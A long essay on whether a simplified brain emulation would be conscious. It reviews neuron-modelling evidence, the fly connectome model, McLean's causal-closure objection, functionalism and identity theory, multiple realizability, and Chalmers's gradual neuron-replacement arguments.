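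The passage describes what ATP can do but does not give the size of these effects in a working brain. If a healthy neuron keeps its ATP nearly constant, a model can use a fixed number for it. If the level varies, a modeller may still capture its effect without tracking molecules, as with the chemical that set a cell's threshold in the earlier example. The Roadmap's level 5 already allows ten variables for each small compartment of a neuron, so an eleventh for ATP would increase the memory needed by about a tenth. Because sleepiness builds up over hours, a model could update a variable for adenosine far less often than one for voltage.

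Sandberg and Bostrom took a similar view of many other complications. They judged it very likely that an emulation would need to include undiscovered neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) and ion channels, but expected these to cause only minor implementation problems once known. They thought glia might also be needed. Modelling glia in the same detail as neurons would require at least ten times as much storage, but would add much less to the processing because glial calcium changes over seconds. So McLean's argument depends less on how many things affect firing than on whether modellers would keep finding more variables to add.

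### How simple a model neuron can be

Researchers can also start from a detailed model of a neuron and see how much they can remove. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. According to a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, it can produce 19 known features of how neurons fire. Izhikevich's own model has only two variables and takes 13 operations, yet can produce 21. It omits the ion channels but keeps the mathematical structure that determines when the cell fires.

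However, both models treat the neuron as a single point, whereas real neurons have branches, called dendrites, that do some of the computing. Suppose a cell receives two excitatory inputs and should fire if either arrives but not if both do. A neuron that only adds up its inputs cannot do this, because two inputs bring it closer to its threshold than one. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes electrical events in dendrites that are strongest when the input only just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is larger, so a single branch can do the task. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a model of a human cell in which about 25 branch-level events, of a different kind, could occur independently at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat cell. A level 4 model made of point neurons would leave out this computation in the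 dendrites.

Researchers have estimated how much more complicated the model has to become. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reports that Poirazi and Mel (2003) needed an artificial neural network with two layers to predict the average firing rate of a detailed model of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) took on the harder task of predicting individual spikes to the millisecond. They fed varied inputs to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict those times. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the simulation well, and they also worked on inputs very different from those used in training.

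Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring synapses that are active together reinforce each other. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The experiment is good evidence that a point neuron is too simple for this kind of cell, and evidence that a model can predict the cell's spikes without representing its ion channels. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses work that uses artificial networks in this way to speed up simulations of large circuits. But the "real" neuron in Beniaguev's experiment was itself a computer model, at roughly level 5 of the Roadmap's scale. It had no astrocytes and could not run short of ATP. The experiment therefore shows what a modeller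 can leave out of a level 5 model, but it can't show whether level 5 itself omits something important.

It also tests only the cell's inputs and outputs. The layers of the artificial network don't correspond one-to-one with the neuron's branches, so a functionalist who thinks events inside the neuron matter to experience could accept the predictions and still reject the substitution.

### A fly brain made of simple neurons

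In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested a much coarser model against living animals. They started from the connectome of an adult fruit fly's central brain and modelled about 127,000 neurons. Each was a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depended on its number of synapses, and each neuron's predicted transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited its targets. The model's only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, and the researchers took all other biophysical values from earlier work.

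A hungry fly extends its proboscis to feed when it tastes sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at MN9, a motor neuron that helps to lift the proboscis. At 100 spikes a second, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

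For a broader test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies. In the flies, they used light to activate genetically modified neurons.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 92 of them. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types it predicted would produce extension did so, although only 14 of the 106 types did. It missed 4 of those 14.

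The model failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom activates MN9. Shiu and colleagues think Phantom may silence a second inhibitory cell that would otherwise hold back the pathway to MN9. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. A modeller could fix this by giving the neurons some background activity, without going below level 4.

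The model gave no role to another cell type, Usnea, although experiments show that it plays a strong part in feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that the model ignored. In Usnea cells alone, they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides, and this had the same effect as silencing the cells. So a chemical that the model left out apparently did change behaviour, as Cao and McLean would expect. Adding it might not require much molecular detail, though, because one more variable for the strength of the signal could be enough.

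Sugar feeding is a good case for a simple model because it is a short reflex with known inputs and outputs. Shiu and colleagues also got accurate predictions for the circuit that makes flies groom their antennae, but they warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right. These results don't show that such a model could reproduce what a fly learns over a week, let alone what a person remembers. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about simulating very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and her doubts concern the brain's functions taken together.

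### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

No one has yet faithfully emulated a whole animal brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body. For mice and humans, researchers have built detailed models of small circuits. They have also run very simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, to show that computers can handle them. Zanichelli's team scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. Most models leave out neuromodulation, and a commenter on an Asimov Press article about the team's report says that basically none simulate glia.

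Researchers mainly lack data. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, but people have fully checked only 104 of them. Mapping cost roughly $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects, down from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short companion to the report, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030.

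Recording activity is harder to scale up. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to collect complete maps, recordings and molecular data from the same small animals, and then find out which details a model needs. They regard this as a strictly empirical question that is still unresolved. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, writes on the page announcing their final report of January 2026 that he now finds human-scale emulation within his lifetime "genuinely plausible", though he is judging the technology and not whether an emulation would be conscious.

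### Circuits that agree until the temperature rises

Even good recordings may not reveal how a circuit works. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Each version had a different combination of synaptic strengths and electrical properties, and widely different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

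If many different settings can produce the same rhythm in nature, an emulation might tolerate errors in its settings too. However, many of the combinations did not produce the normal rhythm, so a modeller can't choose the values freely. A high value in one place may work only because of a low value somewhere else.

The result also means a model can match a circuit's activity for the wrong reasons, and the error may appear only when conditions change. In *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) removed this circuit from crabs and warmed it. Between 7 and 23 °C, its cells kept firing in almost the same order and at the same relative times. At more extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down, though it recovered afterwards. At high temperatures, circuits from crabs kept in cold water also differed more from one another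 than those from crabs kept in warm water.

An emulation fitted to a healthy person at rest could have the same problem. It might behave normally for months and then respond to a simulated fever or drug in a way the person would not have. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so they want experimenters to activate and silence particular neurons and compare the effects.

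### The effect of one extra spike

Small errors might matter because they seem to grow in the cortex rather than die out. London, Roth and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's brain that processes touch from its whiskers. They estimated in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010) that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the next round would contain 784. This growth doesn't continue until every cell is firing, but the pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been without the extra spike.

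An emulation therefore has no realistic chance of following a particular brain spike for spike, but random events must often add or remove spikes in a real brain too. London and his colleagues conclude that much of the variation in neurons' voltages is pure noise. They argue that to compute reliably, the cortex must either use firing rates rather than precise spike timing, or rely on inputs large and sudden enough to stand out from the noise.

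This supports the Roadmap's looser standard, which requires only typical behaviour, but only for errors that resemble the brain's own noise. A model without adenosine would never get sleepy, so it would be wrong in the same direction for hours. The growth of small disturbances makes such a constant bias more worrying, because the bias affects every spike.

### Replies to McLean

Several readers challenged McLean in the comments on his post. One pointed out that perfect causal closure is impossible for almost any interesting system, including a laptop with a wiring fault. McLean agreed and said his claim was about degree. Another reader suggested that "almost perfect" closure, say above 99.9 per cent, would be enough for a description to contain the information relevant to consciousness, and that 95 per cent probably would be too. Nobody has measured the figure for a brain. The crab circuits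 suggest it could be high in ordinary conditions and much lower in unusual ones.

A different objection was that McLean had shown only that mechanisms such as ATP might matter. Leaving ATP out might remove a source of error, or change a few spikes without changing what the brain computes, because the brain has so much redundancy. Sandberg and Bostrom's Roadmap gives some support for this, reporting that about 200 chemicals take part in changing the strength of synapses but that many may perform the same few core functions in parallel. The reader thought McLean needed to identify a mechanism with a major computational role that a model of neurons would miss.

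McLean conceded that each mechanism was a weak case by itself, but replied that there are so many that one of them probably matters. If there were 20 independent mechanisms and each had a 10 per cent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. But on average only two would matter, and a modeller could include those two and ignore the rest. McLean must therefore also claim that each addition brings many others with it. Another reader made much the same point by asking for evidence that the necessary mechanisms would take a lot of computation to simulate. This reader expected that a practical model could match a person's normal behaviour as closely as the same person does when very short of sleep, and that this would be enough for consciousness.

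The last objection was that failing to copy one mind exactly is very different from failing to produce a mind at all. McLean accepted the distinction, said he was arguing only against the claim that a practical simulation would have the same experience as the brain, and promised to change the post to make this clear. Even if his argument succeeds, it leaves open whether an imperfect emulation would be conscious. It also leaves open how much the emulation's experience would differ from the brain's, since an error in predicting spikes doesn't translate directly into an error in what someone feels.

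## What physicalism leaves open and what an argument for functionalism must show

Physicalism doesn't settle whether an emulation would have experiences, even if McLean is wrong about the brain and a level 4 model with a few extra variables captures all the functional organization that affects what a person thinks and does. Many people who believe that the mind is physical would think the question settled in that case, because they believe there is no soul for the emulation to lack.

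Physicalism guarantees the same experiences only for exact physical duplicates. A coarse emulation shares the brain's coarse organization, but not its chemistry, its electric fields or its living cells. Physicalism therefore implies that the emulation has the brain's experiences only if none of the properties it lacks matters to experience.

Functionalism adds to physicalism the claim that anything with the same organization as a brain, at the grain the emulation captures, has the same experiences. Physicalism alone doesn't imply this. An exact physical duplicate of a bronze statue must weigh the same as the original, but a wooden copy with the same shape will weigh less, even though shape and weight are both physical. Similarly, experience could be physical and still differ between a brain and an emulation with the same organization. A functionalist has to show that it doesn't.

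Arguments against zombies don't show that an emulation would be conscious. A zombie, in the usual sense, is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience, and most physicalists deny that zombies are possible. An emulation would not be a physical duplicate of anyone, so a physicalist can reject zombies and still expect the emulation to have no experience.

Functionalism doesn't imply physicalism either. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, quote Hilary Putnam, who first proposed computational functionalism, saying that his hypothesis was compatible with dualism. A soul could have the right organization too. Chalmers combines functionalism and dualism differently. He doesn't think experience is physical, but he treats organizational invariance as a law of nature.

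### The role and what fills it

Physicalists who agree about what pain does can still disagree about what pain is. The word "sedative" has a similar ambiguity. A sedative is anything that makes people sleepy when they take it, and many chemicals do this, though they may taste completely different. The word can mean the role that these chemicals share, or the particular chemical that fills the role in one brand of pill.

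Some pattern of neural activity presumably fills the role of pain in humans, and a pattern of electrical charges in a computer's memory might fill it in an emulation. Whether the emulation would then feel pain depends on whether pain is the role itself or the neural activity that fills it in humans.

| View | What pain is | An emulation with a state in the pain role |
|---|---|---|
| Role functionalism | Having some state or other that plays the role | Is in pain |
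| Filler functionalism | The state that plays the role in a given kind of creature | Has a different filler, which may or may not feel the same |
| Neural identity theory | A particular neural process | Is not in pain unless the computer has that process |
| Biological view | A process that requires living or neural matter | Is not in pain |

Even role functionalism helps the emulation only if a coarse description captures the whole role.

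Filler functionalists accept a functional definition of pain without committing to a view of what an emulation would feel. If the feeling comes from the filler, as the taste of a sedative comes from its chemistry, an emulation could have a state that does everything pain does but feels different, or feels like nothing. An identity theorist needn't deny that the brain computes. Polger and Shapiro point out that J. J. C. Smart's identity theory is only the claim that sensations are brain processes. If those processes turned out to be computations, the theory could still be true.

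### Who has to prove what

A functionalist can try to close the gap in two ways. One is to explain how a certain organization gives rise to experience, so that anyone who understood the organization could see why it feels like something. The other is to show, without explaining this, that the ions, membranes and proteins that realize the organization couldn't make a difference to experience. Critics of functionalism on LessWrong often demand one or the other. They complain that its defenders argue against souls and then write as if they had argued for functionalism.

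No one, functionalist or otherwise, has given a generally accepted explanation of the first kind. If neuroscientists discovered that pain was a particular rhythm in the cortex, we could still ask why that rhythm hurts. Identity theorists often reply that an identity needs no explanation. They say that once we know that water is H₂O, it makes no sense to ask why H₂O always comes with water. A functionalist who identifies pain with a functional role can give the same reply, so the problem is about equally serious for both views.

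Each side's burden of proof on whether the realization matters depends on how much it claims. Someone who promises that an emulation will be conscious claims that nothing the model omits is necessary for experience. Someone who says that no computer could be conscious claims that biology has something necessary, and should say what it is and why nothing in a computer could replace it. McLean agrees in a later post, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, that a person who rules out conscious silicon must do more than reject functionalism, although his confidence in computational functionalism had fallen from about 80 per cent to about 30. A person who only doubts both claims has less to prove, but that doesn't make an unconscious emulation more likely.

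Functionalists sometimes argue that how a mind is physically realized can't matter much because consciousness is robust. A commenter on *Against functionalism*, a dialogue on LessWrong, notes that people stay conscious during a fever, which alters reaction rates in every neuron, and after drinking alcohol or losing large regions of the brain. This is good evidence that consciousness doesn't require an exact arrangement of molecules, but much weaker evidence against the biological view, because a feverish brain is still made of living neurons. Anaesthetics don't settle the matter either, because they remove consciousness by changing the brain's chemistry but also change its functional organization.

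### The argument from what "pain" means

In the 1960s, David Lewis and David Armstrong argued that mental words are already words for causal roles. Lewis's argument, applied to pain, runs as follows:

1. "Pain" means the state that injury typically causes and that typically leads to distress and wincing.
2. In humans, a certain neural state has those causes and effects.
3. So, in humans, pain is that neural state.

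Premise 1 is a claim about meaning, while neuroscientists can check premise 2. The conclusion identifies pain with the brain state that has pain's causes and effects. But if an emulation has its own state with those causes and effects, premise 1 gives good reason to count that state as pain too.

Lewis extended the account to other creatures in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). He imagined a Martian whose pain is the swelling of small cavities in its feet. The Martian is in pain because this state fills the role of pain in Martians. By the same reasoning, an emulation is in pain if it is in the state that fills that role in emulations. This requires emulations to count as their own population. If we instead classified an emulation as an unusual human, the relevant state would be the neural one, which it doesn't have. It would be odd if whether an emulation felt pain depended on how we classified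 it.

Many philosophers reject premise 1 because it leaves out how pain feels. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that we pick out pain by how it feels, so anything that feels that way is pain, whatever causes it. If he is right, someone can know that an emulation has a state in the pain role and still sensibly wonder whether that state hurts. Lewis thought that being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing, which would leave nothing to wonder about. But someone who rejects premise 1 will say that an emulation could have a state in the pain role without being in pain or feeling it.

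The analysis also lacks the detail to establish that the emulation would have the same experience. Common knowledge about pain does not distinguish a toothache from a very slightly duller one. An emulation could be in a state that meets the definition of pain, and even of toothache, but feels somewhat different from the original's. To rule this out, a functionalist would have to add much more detail to the role, and it is doubtful that ordinary speakers mean all of that detail by "toothache".

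### The argument from different kinds of brain

Putnam's argument from multiple realizability, which he gave in 1967, starts from animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* states it in two premises and a conclusion:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can be realized by physically different kinds of state.
2. If a mental kind can be realized in this way, it is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
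3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Pain was Putnam's main example. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel it, although their nervous systems differ greatly, and it seems possible that robots or Martians could feel it too.

The conclusion establishes only what pain is not. Block and Jerry Fodor took the further step to functionalism in 1972. Mousetraps differ in material and design but share a function. If pains also differ physically, Block and Fodor reasoned, a functional description may be abstract enough to cover them all.

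Lewis thought that the identity theory could survive Putnam's argument because pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next. Other philosophers have pointed to temperature, which is the average energy of molecular motion in a gas but something else in a plasma. Defenders of emulation could use Lewis's reply to argue that pain might be yet another state in a computer, but they would still have to show that a computer has such a state.

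Premise 1 is therefore the important one, and the evidence for it comes from behaviour. An octopus, for example, avoids places where something has hurt it. McLean accepts that its pain may play the same role as ours, but asks how anyone knows that it has the same quality. If the only answer is that it plays the same role, the argument for functionalism is circular.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related complaint in 1999, arguing that philosophers compare minds coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers put human and octopus pain in one category because both make the animal avoid harm, but they put the two brains in different categories because of small anatomical differences. Comparing both finely would probably show that the pains differ too, while comparing both coarsely might show that the brains are alike. Neuroscientists routinely study macaque vision to learn about human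 vision, which would hardly work if the two species had nothing important in common.

Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies that using the same grain does not guarantee a neat match, because even a coarse catalogue of mechanisms may contain several that do the same job. His main example is lateral inhibition, in which an active light receptor dampens the signals from its neighbours. This sharpens edges and, according to the standard explanation, also produces Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness.

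Horseshoe crabs and mammals both have lateral inhibition, but their eyes produce it differently. A horseshoe crab has compound eyes, whose units are connected by what looks like a random tangle of fibres. The mammalian retina has orderly layers and far more types of cell. The two retinas also use different neurotransmitters, and engineers have built silicon retinas that produce lateral inhibition without any. Weiskopf thinks it is legitimate to combine a coarse category for the function with finer ones for the mechanisms. A biologist who knows what a group of cells does, but not how, may need a list of possible mechanisms to test.

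This is a convincing case that different physical systems can do the same processing, and the silicon retina is especially relevant to emulation. The case for shared experience is much weaker. Weiskopf says that horseshoe crabs experience Mach bands, but people can't compare a crab's experience with their own, and nobody supposes that a silicon retina sees anything by itself. He also warns that the standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong, and accepts that the bands' exact appearance depends on the exact form of lateral inhibition. An emulation with a different form of lateral inhibition from the brain's might therefore see slightly different bands.

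Lawrence Shapiro questions whether multiple realization makes sense at all. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations, he says, because they share all the properties that matter for pulling corks. Two devices that differ in those properties, he argues, are different kinds of thing and will have few interesting laws in common. The first half of this argument should not worry someone who hopes to be emulated. If a computer shares every property of the brain that matters to experience, it will be conscious, whether or not philosophers count it as a different realization. But we would have to know which properties matter before we could say the computer shares them.

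### Why computing does not settle it

Polger and Shapiro suspect that multiple realization seems obvious to so many philosophers because they think of the mind as a kind of computing, and one program can run on many machines. But a useful analogy with computing doesn't make thinking a computation. We can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but the stomach isn't a computer.

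Polger and Shapiro also think the word "abstract" causes confusion. A program may be abstract in the way a number is, and so not made of anything, whereas a description may be abstract only because it omits details. A physicist calculating how fast a ball rolls down a slope can ignore its colour, but the ball still has one. The coarse description behind an emulation is abstract in this second way, so the chemistry it omits is still in the brain and may be doing something there. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) goes further and accuses computational functionalists of misunderstanding how physics relates to information.

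Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation as roughly independent of its medium, so that only the differences between parts of a signal matter and not what carries it. But he also explains this independence in terms of multiple realizability. Polger and Shapiro object that someone who relies on this definition can't then use the claim that minds compute as independent evidence that minds are multiply realizable.

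Someone who accepts multiple realization might still share Cao's suspicion that only materials much like the brain's own would work. One of the speakers in *Against functionalism* agrees that replacing neurons with functionally identical parts would preserve experience, but suspects that only other neurons could be functionally identical. If so, functionalism could be true and still give no reason to expect a coarse emulation to preserve consciousness.

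### The argument from successful theories

A scientist might take a more direct route and ask which theories of consciousness work. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed into a theory of the brain, is functional. It holds that many specialized processes run unconsciously at the same time, and that information becomes conscious when a central system of limited capacity broadcasts it to the rest. A person can then remember it, reason about it and report it. The argument for functionalism has three steps:

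1. The theory correctly predicts when people are conscious of something.
2. The best explanation of its success is that being conscious of something consists in broadcasting it.
3. An emulation of a human brain would broadcast information in the same way, so it would be conscious.

Step 1 is partly in dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test in *Nature* that compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure. Supporters of both theories helped settle the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and measured their brain activity with scanners or with electrodes inside the skull.

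Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found little sign of the second burst. Frontal areas carried information about what kind of thing people saw, but much less about some details, such as which way a face was turned. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as the picture remained. Activity there lasted that long, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony.

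Experiments like this can distinguish between theories that differ on where and when the brain activity behind an experience occurs. They can't show whether consciousness requires only broadcasting or broadcasting by neurons, because neurons do the broadcasting in every participant's brain. Even if workspace theory had passed every test, an identity theorist could have concluded that consciousness is a particular kind of neural broadcasting. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need a system that broadcasts without neurons, such as an emulation, and some way of telling whether it was conscious, which the emulation wouldn't provide.

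The problem is therefore in step 2, and a better theory of the same type would also face it. McLean makes a similar point about computational models of vision, memory and attention, which can describe the brain very well without showing that the mind is a program. The success of functional theories counts against any view on which human consciousness comes and goes regardless of brain activity. The biological view makes no such claim. It can accept that consciousness goes with broadcasting in living brains, and add that broadcasting is conscious only with something else that computers lack.

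### The argument that there is nothing further to preserve

Illusionists, including Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, reject an assumption that the other arguments leave in place. They think that nobody has phenomenal properties, if that means private qualities of experience over and above what the brain does. People only seem to themselves to have such properties, much as a computer screen shows folders although there are no folders inside the machine. The argument for emulation is then short:

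1. There are no phenomenal qualities beyond the states that make us believe we have them.
2. Those states are functional.
3. So an emulation with the same functional states lacks nothing that we have.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. An illusionist will say that neither the person nor the emulation is conscious in that sense, but that the emulation keeps whatever people were really talking about when they worried about losing their experiences.

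Critics find premise 1 incredible. They argue that if a tooth seems to hurt, then it hurts, whereas a straight stick can look bent in water. With pain, the appearance is what illusionists are trying to deny. Illusionists answer that "seems" describes how the brain represents its own states, and doesn't introduce another feeling that needs explaining. Neither side can easily persuade the other, because they disagree about what a theory of consciousness should explain.

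Premise 2 also needs defending, because whether it holds may depend on the grain of the emulation. Something in the brain monitors its states and produces the belief that they have special qualities. A coarse model might get this process slightly wrong, and the emulation would then have a different illusion or none. So illusionism removes the worry that a functionally perfect emulation might feel nothing, but it leaves open how much detail such an emulation needs.

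Some functionalists hope to use part of the illusionist case. In a discussion of *Abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggests supporting functionalism with debunking arguments, which explain why people hold a belief without assuming that it is true. If neuroscientists could fully explain, in purely functional terms, why people insist that experience is more than function, that insistence would be poor evidence that it is. This argument is closely related to the one from what people say about their experience, which also bears on whether anyone could test an emulation.

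### Whether experience is too exact to be a coarse state

One objection to functionalism applies to coarse states in particular. It is unclear exactly which physical states count as the same coarse state. For example, it is unclear at exactly what voltage a neuron starts to fire, or which molecules at a synapse belong to which cell. Experience, on the other hand, seems exact. There is either something it is like to be in a state or there isn't, and if there is, it is like one particular thing. According to the objection, something exact can't be the same as something with vague edges. McLean uses an argument of this kind against computational functionalism. He says computation is fuzzy because it belongs to our map of a system, whereas consciousness belongs to the territory.

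A modeller could sharpen the edges by stipulation, for example by saying that a neuron fires when its voltage passes −20 millivolts. The objector will then ask why −20 should matter rather than −21. In practice the choice would rarely make a difference, because a spike carries the voltage through the whole range of plausible thresholds in a fraction of a millisecond. But the objection is about what experience is, so even rare cases count.

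A better reply is that mental states may be vague too. People waking from a deep sleep often can't say when they became conscious, and there may be no precise moment. Objects at the edge of vision appear without a definite outline. The commenter on *Abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps* accepts the consequence. They identify mental states with causal roles in things like attention, belief and behaviour, and allow that simple versions of these roles turn up in many places "if you squint".

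The reply is easier to accept for what an experience is like than for whether there is any experience at all. A colour can be neither clearly red nor clearly orange, but it is hard to imagine a state that is neither clearly felt nor clearly unfelt. This may only be a limit of imagination, since trying to imagine such a state means imagining a feeling. The objection is also just as much a problem for most rivals of functionalism, because "neuron" and "living" have vague edges too. An opponent who wanted something perfectly exact would probably have to turn to fundamental physics, and then explain why consciousness survives constant changes at that level.

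### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey targeted 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 completed it. *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) reports that 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32.1 per cent non-physicalism.

A separate question, whose wording appears in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, offered five theories of consciousness. About 33 per cent of respondents favoured functionalism, 22 per cent dualism and 13 per cent the identity theory. Smaller numbers chose panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, or eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists. Functionalism was therefore the most popular theory but lacked a majority, and many physicalists evidently prefer another view. The organizers required only a sixth of participants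 to answer this question, although many others chose to.

The survey also asked about "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)". About 54 per cent answered "death" and 27 per cent "survival". These answers concern whether the original person survives, which is a separate question from whether the emulation would be conscious.

Answers to another survey question suggest that many philosophers distinguish consciousness from personal identity. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 40.1 per cent of respondents answered "death" and 35.2 per cent "survival". If the machine makes an exact physical duplicate, every physicalist should expect the person who steps out to be conscious, so many of those who answered "death" were probably thinking about identity. The higher figure for "death" in the uploading question may partly reflect doubts about digital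 consciousness, but the survey did not collect respondents' reasons.

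## The argument from gradual replacement of neurons

Even without explaining why any organization feels like something, a functionalist can try to show that the material it runs on makes no difference. The best-known attempt is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips. Chalmers argues that if the person's experience disappeared or changed along the way, something very hard to believe would have to be true.

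Chalmers designed the argument to break a stalemate. Block had imagined organizing the population of China to work like a brain, and John Searle had imagined doing the same with water pipes. Both thought it absurd that the result would be conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as absurd for 100 billion neurons to produce consciousness, yet they do. Since intuitions about exotic systems settle so little, he starts with a system that everyone accepts as conscious and changes it gradually.

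### From a person to a robot

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot, his functional isomorph with chips in place of neurons, is in the same situation.

A series of small operations leads from one to the other. Surgeons first replace a single neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals reaching the chip into digital ones, the chip computes a response, and effectors convert this into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. Once two neighbouring neurons have gone, their chips can communicate digitally, so biochemistry remains only around the edge of the growing patch of silicon. If glia matter to how the brain works, the surgeons replace them too. The argument then runs as follows:

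1. Suppose that Robot has no experience.
2. A series of tiny steps leads from Chalmers to Robot, and every system in it has the same functional organization.
3. So somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades away.
4. Experience is very unlikely to vanish at a single step, because this would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature.
5. Experience is very unlikely to fade, because a conscious and rational person would then be massively wrong about their own experience.
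6. So Robot probably does have experience.

Chalmers calls the possibility in premise 4 "suddenly disappearing qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience. If replacing one neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, a surgeon could turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Any particular cut-off point would be arbitrary. The surgeon could also replace the neuron bit by bit, and then replacing a few molecules would be enough to eliminate the experience.

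The possibility in premise 5 is called "fading qualia". Chalmers names someone halfway along the series Joe. Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble, and he claims to see differences between shades that look the same to him. If beliefs are functional states, he believes what he says. His functioning hasn't changed at all. When experience fades in ordinary life, for example as someone falls asleep, their functioning changes too, and they don't insist that they are wide awake.

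Chalmers accepts that fading qualia are logically possible. He asks what we should expect under the actual laws of nature, and argues that one answer is more plausible than the others, without claiming to prove it.

### Two circuits and a switch

The fading qualia argument can't show that Robot's experience is the same as Chalmers's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the systems between them might see a range of intermediate colours. None of these systems would be badly wrong about its experiences, because they would be as intense and as finely distinguished as it claimed. Chalmers uses a second argument, "dancing qualia", to rule this out.

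He divides the series into ten steps, with surgeons replacing another 10 per cent of the brain at each. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must involve a difference that a single person would notice if they had both experiences. Two systems that differ in only a tenth of their make-up can therefore have noticeably different experiences.

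Suppose Chalmers is one of these systems and sees red, while the other sees blue. Surgeons install a copy of the other system's silicon circuit in his head as a backup, with a switch that lets either his own neurons or the backup control the rest of his brain. When someone flips the switch, he becomes almost exactly like the other system, so he should see blue. If they keep flipping it, his experience will alternate between red and blue. But his organization is the same as it would have been without the switching, so he won't exclaim, hesitate or think that something has changed. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an attentive person could miss such a change.

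He adds that if such a thing were possible, it might be happening to everyone already. The molecules in our neurons change constantly without affecting how the neurons function, and he sees no principled reason why a change to silicon should affect experience when these changes don't. An obvious reply from a defender of the biological view is that the molecular changes leave a living neuron in place.

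The limit of one-tenth is a compromise. If the switch replaced half the brain, it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers thinks 20 or 25 per cent might be acceptable. Smaller circuits require more steps, so a larger overall difference could be divided into unnoticeable ones. Even with ten steps, the argument can't exclude a shift from dark red to a slightly darker red. Chalmers considers a law that allowed only such tiny shifts odd, and in any case harmless. If colour experience depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could replace that whole area at once.

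The argument has another gap concerning speed, which matters because emulations might run much faster or slower than a brain. Surgeons can't expect a circuit to work when connected to a brain that runs at a different speed. Chalmers replies that they could first slow down or speed up one of the systems. This leaves open whether changing the speed itself alters experience, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed altered the colours someone experiences when nothing else did.

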